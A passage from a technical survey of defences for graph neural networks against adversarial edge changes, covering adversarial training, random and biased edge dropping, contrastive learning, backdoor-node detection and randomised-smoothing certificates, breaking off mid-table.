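The learned number $\gamma_k$ sets how much the model relies on information from $k$ steps away. If every $\gamma_k$ except $\gamma_0$ is zero, the model's predictions don't depend on the edges. After self-training and adversarial training with a budget of 100% of the edges, the model had memorised which features went with which predicted class. Its accuracy on Cora was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.4% after a PR-BCD attack with the same budget.

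### Results on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues then repeated the experiments inductively, keeping the test nodes out of the training graph. They also wanted an attack with local limits, because PR-BCD with a purely global budget often changed more edges at a node than the node originally had. After training against such attacks, GPRGNN used little besides each node's own features, which is the over-robustness described in the previous section.

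Their attack, LR-BCD, changes only the projection step of PR-BCD. It sorts the candidate flips by value and goes down the list, accepting a flip only if the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes have room for it. On most graphs they set each local budget to half the node's degree, rounded down, so the attack can't change any edge at a node with a single neighbour.

The table shows accuracy on Citeseer after an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, or roughly 90 edge flips for about 210 test nodes. The training attacks also used LR-BCD, but with a 20% budget. GAT weights each neighbour by a learned attention score. APPNP resembles GPRGNN but has fixed $\gamma_k$, while ChebNetII learns its weights in a different mathematical form.

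| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training plus adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| GAT | 29.4% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| APPNP | 48.3% | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| ChebNetII | 55.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| GPRGNN | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |

GPRGNN performed best, and its clean accuracy of 73.7% was slightly higher than the ordinary GCN's 72.0%. But much of the improvement came from self-training rather than from training on attacked graphs. That part of the gain is real, because self-training can't leak the labels of unseen nodes. For the GCN, adversarial training added only 1.7 points, which is within the uncertainty of an average over three data splits. It added more for GPRGNN on Cora-ML, where accuracy under a 25% PR-BCD attack rose from 54.9% with self-training alone to 69.0%.

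Gosch and colleagues attribute GPRGNN's advantage to its flexibility, since training can change how far information travels through the graph. Later evidence is mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) studies models that can pass information between nodes without following the edges. Some were more fragile than ordinary GNNs before adversarial training, which could make them significantly more robust. But *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) reports 67.6% for an adversarially trained GCN on Citeseer under a 25% LR-BCD attack, against 65.4% for GPRGNN. The ranking of architectures may therefore depend on details of training.

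Results were weakest on OGB-arXiv, the largest graph in Gosch and colleagues' experiments. Training GPRGNN with a 5% LR-BCD budget raised its accuracy under the same attack from 54.6% to 55.9%. Under a 5% PR-BCD attack, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 53.4%, so the defence did slight harm even within its budget. APPNP gained more, up to 5.6 points. Every training node in this graph has a label, so self-training has no role.

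### Random changes instead of adversarial ones

Attacking the model at every training step is expensive, so it would be convenient if random changes worked as well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, compared the two for changes to edges, features, weights and hidden vectors. They treat all four as changes to the hidden vectors. In a layer that computes $H = AXW$, for example, changing the edges by $\Delta_A$ gives

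$$(A + \Delta_A)XW = H + \Delta_A XW$$

The last term is a change to $H$. Changing the features or weights also adds a term to $H$, so Yang and colleagues perturb the hidden vectors directly in their method, PerturbEmbedding. In the adversarial version, they train a second network to generate harmful perturbations, which avoids a separate gradient search at each step.

Across three models and seven graphs, PerturbEmbedding was more accurate with random perturbations in 11 of the 21 combinations and with adversarial ones in the other 10. The difference was less than a percentage point in every combination except a GCN on Squirrel, where accuracy was 56.5% with adversarial perturbations and 51.1% with random ones.

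These figures are for clean graphs, so they show that random noise is about as good for ordinary accuracy, but they don't measure resistance to attack. In separate tests, Yang and colleagues added random edges to two graphs, and models trained with random perturbations held up better than those trained without them. Random training should help most against this kind of change.

A limit on how far the hidden vectors move in training also doesn't correspond to a budget of edge flips. Any set of flips changes these vectors, but one new edge to a node with unusual features could move them further than the limit allows. When Yang and colleagues did perturb edges, they only deleted them, whereas most of Metattack's flips are additions.

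Their comparison also shows that adversarial training on edges can substantially lower clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues' method slightly raised a GCN's clean accuracy on the three citation graphs, but lowered it on two heterophilous graphs, from 50.7% to 39.0% on Squirrel and from 82.1% to 72.4% on Penn94.

### Weak attacks during training

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the attacks that the inner search finds. Gradients can mislead this search because they measure the effect of a tiny change in one edge, while a real flip adds or removes the whole edge. In the plain-average model from the first section, the target's average starts at 1, and the gradient for a new hostile edge is −2/3. Two such edges lower the average to 0.2, but extrapolating from the gradient gives −1/3, which would reverse the prediction. PGD corrects some of this error by recomputing the gradient as it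 goes, but *EvA* shows that two flips together can also have the opposite effect to each one alone.

Gosch and colleagues' results show that PR-BCD can miss stronger attacks within its budget. PR-BCD is allowed to produce any graph that LR-BCD can, because it has the same global budget and no local limits, so a perfect PR-BCD search would do at least as much damage. Yet on Citeseer, an ordinary GAT was 35.7% accurate under a 25% PR-BCD attack and only 29.4% accurate under LR-BCD.

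*EvA* reports that PR-BCD barely improved when given more computation, whether through more steps or through blocks of up to four million pairs. The attack in that paper uses no gradients. It starts with many random sets of flips. Over many generations, it keeps the sets that lower accuracy most, combines them and randomly changes the results. On average it reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. Using it inside the training loop would take a lot of computation, because it has to run the model on every candidate set in every generation.

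Even gradient attacks usually run for fewer steps in training than in testing. Gosch and colleagues used 20 steps in training and at least 400 in the final test. They trained without attacks for the first ten epochs to keep training stable, and also attacked the validation nodes to decide when to stop. An epoch on OGB-arXiv took about ten seconds, so the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take more than eight hours. Xu and colleagues needed 1,000 training iterations, each with 20 attack steps, instead of the usual 200 iterations, so they computed about 100 times as many gradients as in ordinary training.

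### Attacks larger than the training budget

A defender who trains with a 5% budget has no assurance about an attacker who changes 10% of the edges. Xu and colleagues tested this on Cora by varying the two budgets separately. The table shows the GCN's error rates:

| Budget in the attack | No adversarial training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
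| 5% | 27.9% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 32.7% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| 20% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

Training with a 5% budget gave almost no protection against a 10% attack. Training with a 20% budget raised the error rate on clean graphs and did little against smaller attacks. At each attack size, the model trained with the matching budget did best. Xu and colleagues recommend 10% as a compromise. The exact figures are doubtful because the experiment was transductive, but a defender still has good reason to estimate the attacker's abilities before choosing a training budget.

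Protection sometimes extends to attacks stronger than those used in training. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a system that looks for malicious traffic in a graph of network connections. Training on mild attacks also made the system more robust to severe ones, including attacks that disguised malicious activity with extra harmless-looking traffic. The training graphs also contained manipulated harmless traffic, so the severe attacks were similar in kind to those in training, though larger.

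Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, explain why defenders can't simply train with a very large budget. They split the training loss into two parts:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{unaffected}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{affected}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of nodes with no flip close enough to influence their prediction. $\lambda$ shrinks quickly as the budget grows, so the model learns less from clean neighbourhoods. In a two-layer GCN, a flip between two nodes with four neighbours each affects at least those two nodes and their eight neighbours. The 271 flips in a 5% budget on Cora could therefore affect all 2,708 nodes if they were spread out enough. At large budgets, many altered neighbourhoods also stop being good evidence of the node's class, so the model learns from misleading examples.

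Lee and Park instead train two separate models. An ordinary classifier learns from the clean graph, while a "purifier" learns to reconstruct the clean graph from randomly altered copies. The purifier can train with a large budget without reducing what the classifier learns from clean data. At prediction time, the purifier corrects the incoming graph in several small steps before the classifier uses it. Lee and Park report better robustness than earlier defences across several datasets and attacks. However, the purifier can still remove genuine edges or miss adversarial ones, and an attacker who knows about it can choose flips it is likely to leave in place.

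## Randomising the graph during training

Dropping random edges during training takes far less computation than attacking the model at every step, and the defender doesn't need to choose a budget first. The best-known version is *DropEdge* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2019). In each training epoch, it removes a fixed proportion $p$ of the edges, picked uniformly at random, and recomputes the GCN's edge weights for the smaller graph. With $p = 0.5$ on Cora, the model trains on a different set of about 2,700 edges each epoch. It uses the full graph at prediction time.

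Rong and colleagues designed the method to improve accuracy rather than security. Deep GCNs suffer from over-smoothing, in which each extra layer mixes a node's vector with those of more distant nodes until all the vectors become similar. Removing edges slows the mixing, and varying the graph makes it harder for the model to memorise a small training set. Other researchers then tried random dropping as a defence, because a model trained not to rely on any particular edge may also rely less on one that an attacker has added.

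### Why uniform dropping doesn't filter out an attack

Suppose a node has $d$ honest neighbours and $k$ adversarial ones, and each edge survives with probability $1-p$. On average, $(1-p)d$ honest and $(1-p)k$ adversarial neighbours remain, so the adversarial share is

$$\frac{(1-p)k}{(1-p)d + (1-p)k} = \frac{k}{d+k}$$

Randomly dropping edges doesn't change the average share of a node's neighbours that are hostile. If a node has four honest neighbours and two hostile ones, and $p = 0.5$, a copy of the graph keeps two honest neighbours and one hostile one on average. A quarter of the copies contain neither hostile edge, but another quarter contain both. Rong and colleagues count this property as an advantage because dropping edges doesn't bias what a node receives from its neighbours, but it also means that dropping doesn't remove the bias an attacker has added.

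The calculation leaves out the node's own features, which edge dropping never removes. In the plain-average model from the first section, a target with two honest and four hostile neighbours has a sum of −1 on the full graph, so the model misclassifies it. After dropping, the expected sum is $1 + (1-p)(2-4)$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$ and +0.5 at $p = 0.75$. Heavy dropping at prediction time can therefore restore the right answer, but only by reducing the influence of all neighbours, including the honest ones. DropEdge drops nothing at prediction time, so the target still receives messages from all four hostile neighbours.

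Any gain from uniform dropping must therefore come from what the model learns during training or from a vote over many altered copies of the graph at prediction time.

### Training a model to rely on many neighbours

*Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces GRAND, a method that makes this learning explicit. Each training epoch has four steps.

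1. **Drop.** Set all the features of each node to zero with probability $\delta$, and divide the remaining features by $1-\delta$ so that their expected values stay the same.
2. **Propagate.** Average the features over paths of up to $K$ steps, using $\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat{A}^k$.
3. **Classify.** Feed each node's averaged features to an ordinary neural network that doesn't use the graph. Repeat these three steps to get several sets of predictions.
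4. **Compare.** Penalise wrong predictions on labelled nodes, and penalise disagreement between the sets of predictions on all nodes.

Zeroing a node's features has the same effect as deleting all the messages it sends. To measure disagreement between the predictions for a node, GRAND averages them, shifts the average towards the most likely class, and adds up each prediction's squared distance from the result. With a typical setting, an average of 60% for one class and 40% for the other becomes 69% and 31%. At prediction time GRAND uses all the features.

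Feng and colleagues worked out what the disagreement penalty does in a simplified model with two classes and a single layer of weights $W$. If $z_i$ is the predicted probability for node $i$, its penalty is approximately

$$z_i^2(1-z_i)^2 \cdot \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j \bar{A}_{ij}^2\,(X_j W)^2$$

Each term in the sum is the square of what node $j$ contributes to the score of node $i$. If one neighbour contributes 1, the sum is 1. If four neighbours contribute 0.25 each, the total contribution is the same but the sum is only 0.25. The penalty therefore encourages the model to spread each score's evidence over many neighbours, which should limit the damage from a single hostile edge. It does not limit the damage from four hostile neighbours that each contribute −0.25.

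The model can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, because $z^2(1-z)^2$ is about 28 times smaller at $z = 0.95$ than at $z = 0.5$. Feng and colleagues warn that GRAND may fail on graphs with little homophily, because it relies on neighbours to make up for a node's missing features. They report that GRAND is more robust than earlier GNNs, but that claim needs testing with attacks designed against GRAND, which a later section covers.

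### Noise in the hidden vectors

A defender can also leave the graph unchanged and add noise inside the network. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, propose NoisyGNN, which adds normally distributed noise to the node vectors in selected layers. Drawing the noise takes almost no computation, while some other defences compare the nodes at the ends of every edge. The paper's introduction describes adding noise only during training, but its theoretical analysis assumes noise at prediction time as well.

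For a two-layer GCN, the analysis bounds how far the distribution of outputs can move when the graph changes by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\big(\lVert W^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the amount of noise, and the other factors measure the size of the weights and features. Doubling $\beta$ halves the bound, while doubling $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. More noise also hides useful information, so the defender can't increase it indefinitely.

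The bound is hard to translate into a budget of edge flips because it uses the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix, which is the largest factor by which that change can stretch a vector. Adding 399 edges to one node gives a norm of about 20, while adding 399 edges that share no nodes gives a norm of 1, the same as adding a single edge.

Ennadir and colleagues also define robustness as an average over all permitted graphs, and state that it implies worst-case robustness, which isn't true of averages in general. If one permitted graph in a thousand changes the prediction, the average effect is tiny, but an attacker will look for that graph.

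In experiments, NoisyGNN did best against small attacks. Under Metattack with a 5% budget on Cora, a GCN with noise was 81.2% accurate, the highest of five defended GCNs. With a 10% budget, its accuracy fell to 74.5%, behind the 76.7% of GNN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. On PubMed with a 10% budget, it was 73.3% accurate, compared with 84.1% for GNNGuard, another method that prunes edges. The noise also helped when combined with pruning, raising GNN-Jaccard's accuracy from 66.7% to 69.6% under a 25% attack on Cora.

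### Choosing which edges to change

The pruning methods did better against larger attacks because they don't treat all edges alike. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation and Attack*, use the same idea to explain why changing edges can either help or harm a model. They write both kinds of change as

$$A' = A \oplus P$$

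where $P$ contains a 1 for every pair of nodes to flip and $\oplus$ carries out the flips. A defender looks for a $P$ that lowers the model's loss on the true classes, and an attacker looks for one that lowers its loss on wrong classes. The attacker usually keeps $P$ small to avoid notice, while some augmentation methods remove more than half of the edges.

On a homophilous graph, the effect depends largely on whether the flips raise or lower homophily. If 80 of a graph's 100 edges join nodes of the same class, removing 10 of the 20 edges between classes raises that share from 80% to 89%. Adding 10 edges between classes instead lowers it to 73%. Removing 50 edges at random leaves it at about 80%, just as uniform dropping leaves the share of hostile neighbours unchanged.

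Liu and colleagues built a tool that can either augment a graph or attack it. To augment the graph, it removes edges between classes and adds edges within them, and to attack it, it does the reverse. On PubMed, augmentation raised a GCN's accuracy from 79.4% to 79.9%, while the attack lowered it to 76.7%. A second version of the attack first removes "bridges", edges whose loss disconnects part of the graph, because this leaves more nodes with few neighbours. It lowered another model's (DAGNN's) accuracy on Citeseer from 75.3% to 64.1%.

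A defender who wants to raise homophily at unlabelled nodes doesn't know their classes, and has to guess from other signs which edges are hostile. Chen, Li and Wu, in *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks via Dropping Graph Connections*, use degree and feature similarity. Their method, DropCONN, keeps an edge with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\deg(i)\,\deg(j)}{\deg(i)+\deg(j)} \cdot S_{ij}$$

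where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two nodes' features. For papers, it is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together. The formula follows from two habits of existing attacks, which succeed most easily at low-degree nodes and tend to link them to dissimilar ones. An edge between papers with no words in common never survives.

Biased dropping can change the hostile share. If honest edges survive with probability $q_h$ and hostile ones with probability $q_a$, the share among the expected survivors is

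$$\frac{k\,q_a}{d\,q_h + k\,q_a}$$

The invented example below applies DropCONN's formula to a target with four honest and two hostile neighbours. Each honest neighbour has four links, and its similarity to the target is 0.15.

| Hostile neighbours | Weight of each honest edge | Weight of each hostile edge | Hostile share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dropping | – | – | 33% |
| Two links, similarity 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.045 | 6% |
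| 20 links, similarity 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 49% |

Against a typical attack, the formula removes most of the influence of the adversarial edges. But an attacker who knows the formula can choose well-connected nodes that resemble the target, and DropCONN then keeps the attacker's edges more often than the genuine ones. Each of these edges may do less harm, since nodes similar to the target change the prediction less. Still, the attack may weaken only slightly, as it did when Jo and colleagues adapted an attack to evade similar tests.

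During training, DropCONN samples a new subgraph for each layer. At prediction time, it averages the model's outputs over many subgraphs sampled with the same probabilities. Chen, Li and Wu tested it on poisoned graphs, training every model after the attack. Five Nettack changes per target reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.5% to 40.8%. With one to five changes per target, DropCONN was 1.9 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the GCN, and 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than the best of three alternatives that included DropEdge. It still misclassified more than half of the targets after five changes. On the clean graph, DropCONN was one point less accurate than the GCN, while DropEdge was 1.3 points more accurate.

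Removing feature similarity from the formula lowered DropCONN's score on Cora by 2.7 points on average, which indicates that much of its advantage came from identifying suspicious edges. Averaging over subgraphs made little difference when the attack changed only one or two edges, but it mattered more against larger attacks. None of the attacks was designed to account for DropCONN's formula.

*ADEdgeDrop* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed formula with a second neural network that predicts which edges to keep. It first converts the graph into a line graph, in which every original edge becomes a node and two nodes are linked if their original edges share an endpoint. A GNN then scores each edge using its own data and that of neighbouring edges. The main model trains on the edges that score above a threshold, and its node vectors become the input for the next round of scoring.

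The scoring network's training target is 1 for edges between nodes with similar features and 0 for other edges. The word "adversarial" in the method's full name refers to worst-case noise that training adds to the edge scores, not to an attack on the graph. An attacker who links similar nodes of different classes is therefore as much of a problem for ADEdgeDrop as for DropCONN.

Chen, Wu and colleagues found that ADEdgeDrop raised a GCN's clean accuracy on all eight of their test graphs, for example from 77.1% to 78.5% on PubMed. They tested its robustness only by adding or removing 5% to 40% of the edges at random. Adding edges reduced accuracy more than removing them under every method, and ADEdgeDrop usually lost less accuracy than the other methods. These results are relevant to faulty data, but they provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who chooses which edges to change.

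The method also becomes computationally demanding on dense graphs. A node with 100 neighbours produces 4,950 links in the line graph, one for each pair of its edges. For OGB-arXiv, Chen, Wu and colleagues had to discard edges between dissimilar nodes before building the line graph.

### Training two altered copies to agree

Contrastive learning uses random changes to train a model without labels. The trainer makes two altered copies, or views, of the same graph and runs both through a GNN called the encoder. The encoder learns to give the two views similar vectors, and to give views of different graphs different ones. If $s^+$ is the similarity score for the matching pair and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores for mismatched pairs, a common loss is

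$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

With a matching score of 2 and three mismatched scores of 0, the loss is −0.90. If the matching score falls to 1 because the encoder produces less similar vectors for the two views, the loss rises to 0.10. The same approach works for the nodes of a single graph. Once the encoder is trained, a simple classifier learns to predict classes from its vectors.

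Contrastive learning has made image and text models more robust. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it might do the same for graph models, so that an encoder that ignores random edge changes also ignores hostile ones. They used adaptive attacks computed on the full trained model, encoder and classifier together. They attacked after training, allowed changes to 5% of the edges, and recorded the most damaging of several attacks, including PGD and PR-BCD.

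They tested three contrastive methods for classifying whole graphs. GraphCL makes its views by dropping nodes, changing edges, hiding features or sampling part of the graph. AD-GCL trains a second network to drop the edges whose removal makes a view hardest to match with the original. InfoGraph trains the vectors of a graph's parts to match the vector of the whole, without making altered views. They compared these methods with a GCN and a GIN, which is a GNN that adds up neighbours' vectors without scaling them by degree. The table shows the accuracy each model lost, as a percentage of its clean accuracy, on two sets of protein graphs (PROTEINS and DD) and one of chemical compounds (NCI1).

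| Model | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 8% | 55% | 88% |
| GIN | 30% | 49% | 75% |
| InfoGraph | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| GraphCL | 39% | 56% | 75% |
| AD-GCL | 64% | 80% | 62% |

On PROTEINS and NCI1, all three contrastive models lost more than either ordinary model. But on DD, the GCN, an ordinary model, fell furthest, from 70.0% to 8.6%. Some of the gap on PROTEINS may come from the choice of network rather than contrastive training. For example, InfoGraph uses a GIN as its encoder, and an ordinary GIN lost 30% there. But InfoGraph lost 51%, so its encoder can't explain the whole difference.

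AD-GCL shows that testing only with random edge changes can be very misleading. On DD, flipping random edges reduced its accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.2%, but the PR-BCD attack reduced it to 29.2%. Training on the edge deletions that are hardest to match didn't protect the encoder against an attacker who could also add edges and aimed to change the predicted class.

Guerranti and colleagues found mixed results for node classification, where they tested GraphCL again along with GCA and DGI. GCA drops the least important edges more often, judging importance by how central each edge is in the graph. DGI keeps the edges but scrambles the node features, and trains the encoder to tell the real graph from the scrambled one.

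| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| GraphCL | 24% | 22% | 27% |
| GCA | 22% | 28% | 28% |
| DGI | 9% | 7% | 5% |

GraphCL and GCA lost about as much accuracy as the GCN, while DGI lost far less and had the highest clean accuracy. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise a corrupted graph may help more than learning to treat two views as the same. Encoder size doesn't explain the difference, because DGI and GraphCL both used one layer of 512 numbers per node on Cora. A better search for adversarial edge changes might still damage DGI more.

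The paper gives conflicting figures for OGB-arXiv. Its summary reports that the GCN lost 83% of its accuracy and GraphCL 73%, but in the detailed results the GCN lost 27% and GraphCL 42%. DGI lost 11% in both. The two sets of figures rank the GCN and GraphCL in opposite orders of robustness, so neither supports a conclusion about contrastive learning on large graphs.

*Less is More* (2025) gets its two views from different networks instead of random changes to the graph. It trains the output of a GCN, which uses the edges, to agree with the output of a network that uses only each node's features. On Cora, this model was less accurate than other contrastive models on the clean graph but more accurate under strong attacks. It also did better when PGD and PR-BCD attacked edges and features together with full access to the model. The features give the model information that edge changes can't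 alter, but this may also make it over-robust.

### Using random dropping to find poisoned nodes

Random dropping can also show which training nodes an attacker has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, a kind of poisoning, the attacker attaches a small group of new nodes, called a trigger, to some training nodes and labels those training nodes with a chosen class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class, so the attacker can later attach a similar trigger to any node to get the same prediction. The model works normally on other nodes.

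A poisoned node's prediction depends on the trigger, so it should change sharply when the edge to the trigger disappears. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) based their defence, RIGBD, on this observation in *Robustness-Inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*.

1. Train a model on the poisoned graph and record its predictions $p_i$.
2. Make $K$ copies of the graph, dropping each edge with probability $\beta$, and record the predictions $p_i^k$ on each copy.
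3. Score each labelled node by how much its predictions change, $s(i) = \sum_k \mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_i^k)$, where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. Take the label of the highest-scoring node as the attacker's chosen class. Go down the ranking and mark nodes as poisoned until two nodes in a row have other labels.

For this test, RIGBD uses a GCN that leaves out each node's own features. If the model included them, dropping edges would give them more weight and could change the predictions for clean nodes too. Zhang and colleagues proved that without these features, and under simplifying assumptions about the graph, dropping edges leaves a layer's expected output at a clean node unchanged. They also proved that the outputs of nodes with more neighbours are less likely to differ greatly from the expected output.

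With $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$, a trigger attached by one edge is detached in ten copies on average. If two edges attach it, both are missing from five copies on average, and the chance that at least one copy lacks both is 99.7%. Removing one edge at a time would never detach such a trigger completely, and it failed to stop the attack in an experiment with two-edge triggers on OGB-arXiv.

Deleting the poisoned nodes isn't enough, because some triggers resemble the normal neighbours of nodes in the attacker's chosen class. On Cora, such triggers made even a GCN trained on a clean graph predict that class 35% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. RIGBD therefore keeps the suspect nodes and trains a new model to give them a low probability of belonging to the chosen class.

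Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD on OGB-arXiv against DPGBA, an attack whose triggers resemble ordinary nodes. The attack succeeded on 95.6% of targets with a GCN and on almost none with RIGBD, while clean accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 65.2%. RIGBD found 90.5% of the poisoned nodes, and 93.9% of the nodes it marked were poisoned. When predictions were made by a vote over randomly thinned graphs, without the detection step, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 58.4%.

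The new training objective contributed a lot to this result. When Zhang and colleagues used only two copies and dropped 10% of the edges, RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, but the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time. Deleting those nodes and training an ordinary model left the success rate at about 80%.

In tests by *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025), about half of the backdoor attacks succeeded against RIGBD in one setting, and under 6% in seven others. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) argues that existing backdoor defences often remove many clean nodes or fail to neutralise triggers fully. An attacker who knows about RIGBD could also attach each trigger with more edges. With five edges, only about 3% of the copies would lack all five, so the trigger would often not be completely detached in any of 20 copies.

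## Proving a prediction stable by voting over randomised graphs

A defence may survive every attack that researchers have tried and still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing can give a stronger assurance, called a *certificate*: a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes a given prediction, however the attacker chooses the edges. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs an ordinary GNN on each and takes a majority vote. The ordinary network is the *base classifier* $f$, and the vote is the *smoothed classifier* $g$. If $\phi(A)$ is a random copy of the graph $A$, the smoothed prediction for a node is

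$$g(A) = \arg\max_y \; \Pr\big(f(\phi(A)) = y\big)$$

Researchers first developed the method for images, where it usually adds a little random noise to every pixel. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adapted it to GNNs.

The attacker can change the graph that the defender copies, but the base classifier gives the same answer whenever the clean and attacked graphs produce the same random copy. Two graphs that differ in a few edges share many possible copies, so a small attack can shift only a limited share of the votes. This argument depends only on the votes, so it works for any GNN, including one that classifies whole graphs. Earlier certificates, such as the one for π-PPNP in the section on budgets, work only for a few kinds of model.

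### Separate noise for edges and non-edges

The simplest noise flips every pair of nodes between connected and unconnected with the same probability, but in a sparse graph even a low probability adds more random edges than there are real ones. In Cora-ML, each node has 2,809 possible neighbours and about six actual ones. With a flip probability of 0.01, each node gains about 28 random edges, most to papers on other topics. In PubMed, each node would gain nearly 200.

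Noise this weak also makes predictions hard to certify. With a flip probability of 0.01, a prediction needs about 99.5% of the votes before the defender can certify it against a single edge flip. A higher flip probability would lower this threshold but add even more random edges.

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete each existing edge with one probability, $p_-$, and add each absent edge with another, $p_+$. With $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.001$, a paper with six neighbours in the Cora-ML citation graph keeps 3.6 of them on average and gains 2.8 random ones. The certificate also has two radii, $r_a$ and $r_d$, and covers every attack that adds at most $r_a$ edges and deletes at most $r_d$, anywhere in the graph.

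### Noise that only deletes edges

The calculation is easiest when the noise never adds an edge ($p_+ = 0$). Let $p$ be the winning class's share of the votes on the clean graph.

Suppose the attacker adds $r_a$ edges. The noise removes all of them from a copy with probability $p_-^{r_a}$. What remains is an ordinary random copy of the clean graph, so the base classifier still votes for the original class with probability $p$. In all other copies, at least one new edge survives. The clean graph could never have produced these copies, so its votes reveal nothing about them, and the proof assumes that the base classifier gets every one of them wrong. The original class keeps its majority if

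$$p \cdot p_-^{\,r_a} > 0.5$$

Now suppose the attacker deletes $r_d$ edges instead. Every copy of the attacked graph is also a possible copy of the clean graph, one in which the noise happened to delete those same edges. Such copies make up a share $p_-^{\,r_d}$ of all clean copies. On the clean graph, a share $1-p$ of the votes went to other classes. In the worst case, all of those votes came from these particular copies, where they make up a share $(1-p)/p_-^{\,r_d}$. This is less than half if

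$$p > 1 - 0.5\,p_-^{\,r_d}$$

With $p_- = 0.8$, the winning class needs more than the following share of the votes:

| Edges changed | If the attacker adds them | If the attacker deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.744 |
| 4 | No share is enough | 0.795 |
| 10 | No share is enough | 0.946 |

The defender cannot certify four additions at this noise level, because the noise removes all four from only 41% of the copies. The base classifier might misclassify the other 59%, so even a unanimous vote on the clean graph does not guarantee that the prediction would survive the attack. Certifying $r_a$ additions requires $p_-^{\,r_a} > 0.5$. To cover the 12 payments that the fraudster in the earlier example could add at his own account, the noise would have to delete more than 94% of the edges. An account with ten links would then keep fewer than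 one on average.

For an attack that both adds and deletes edges, the two conditions combine into

$$p_-^{\,r_a}\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r_d}}\right) > 0.5$$

One addition and two deletions at $p_- = 0.8$ therefore need $p > 0.76$.

The appendix of Bojchevski and colleagues' paper treats the same case by dividing the copies into three sets: those that only the clean graph can produce, those that only the attacked graph can produce, and those that both can. Its formulas lead to the conditions above, apart from a misprint. The appendix gives the probability that a copy of the clean graph falls in the shared set as $p_-^{\,r_a}$, but the exponent should be $r_d$, since the probability that the copy falls outside that set is $1 - p_-^{\,r_d}$.

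### Noise that also adds edges

If the noise can add edges too, any copy can come from either graph, though not with the same probability. The proof then has to consider every base classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Let $A'$ be the attacked graph and $y$ the winning class. The worst-case base classifier $h$ gives $y$ its share $p$ on copies of $A$ and as few votes as possible on copies of $A'$:

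$$\rho = \min_h \Pr\big(h(\phi(A')) = y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(h(\phi(A)) = y\big) = p$$

The real base classifier satisfies the same condition, so on the attacked graph it gives $y$ at least a fraction $\rho$ of the votes. If $\rho$ exceeds 0.5 for every attack within the budget, the smoothed prediction can't change. Checking attacks that use the whole budget is enough, because smaller attacks don't make $\rho$ any lower.

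Trying every possible classifier would be hopeless, but most of the graph drops out of the problem. The noise treats a pair of nodes identically in both graphs unless the attacker has flipped it. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore group the copies by $q$, the number of attacker-flipped pairs on which a copy differs from $A$. All copies $Z$ with the same $q$ have the same likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\phi(A)=Z)}{\Pr(\phi(A')=Z)} = \left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a-q}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d-q}$$

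Since $q$ runs from 0 to $r_a + r_d$, there are $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, or *regions*. The worst-case classifier votes for $y$ on the copies that count least after the attack, which are those with the highest ratio. A greedy calculation finds it exactly:

1. Start with the region that has the highest ratio, and assign its copies to $y$.
2. Move to the next region, and continue until the assigned copies have total probability $p$ under the clean graph. The last region may be used only in part.
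3. Add up the probabilities of the assigned copies under the attacked graph. The total is $\rho$.

Suppose the attacker deletes one edge and adds another, with $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.2$. The regions are:

| Edges that the copy contains | $q$ | Probability from the clean graph | Probability from the attacked graph | Ratio |
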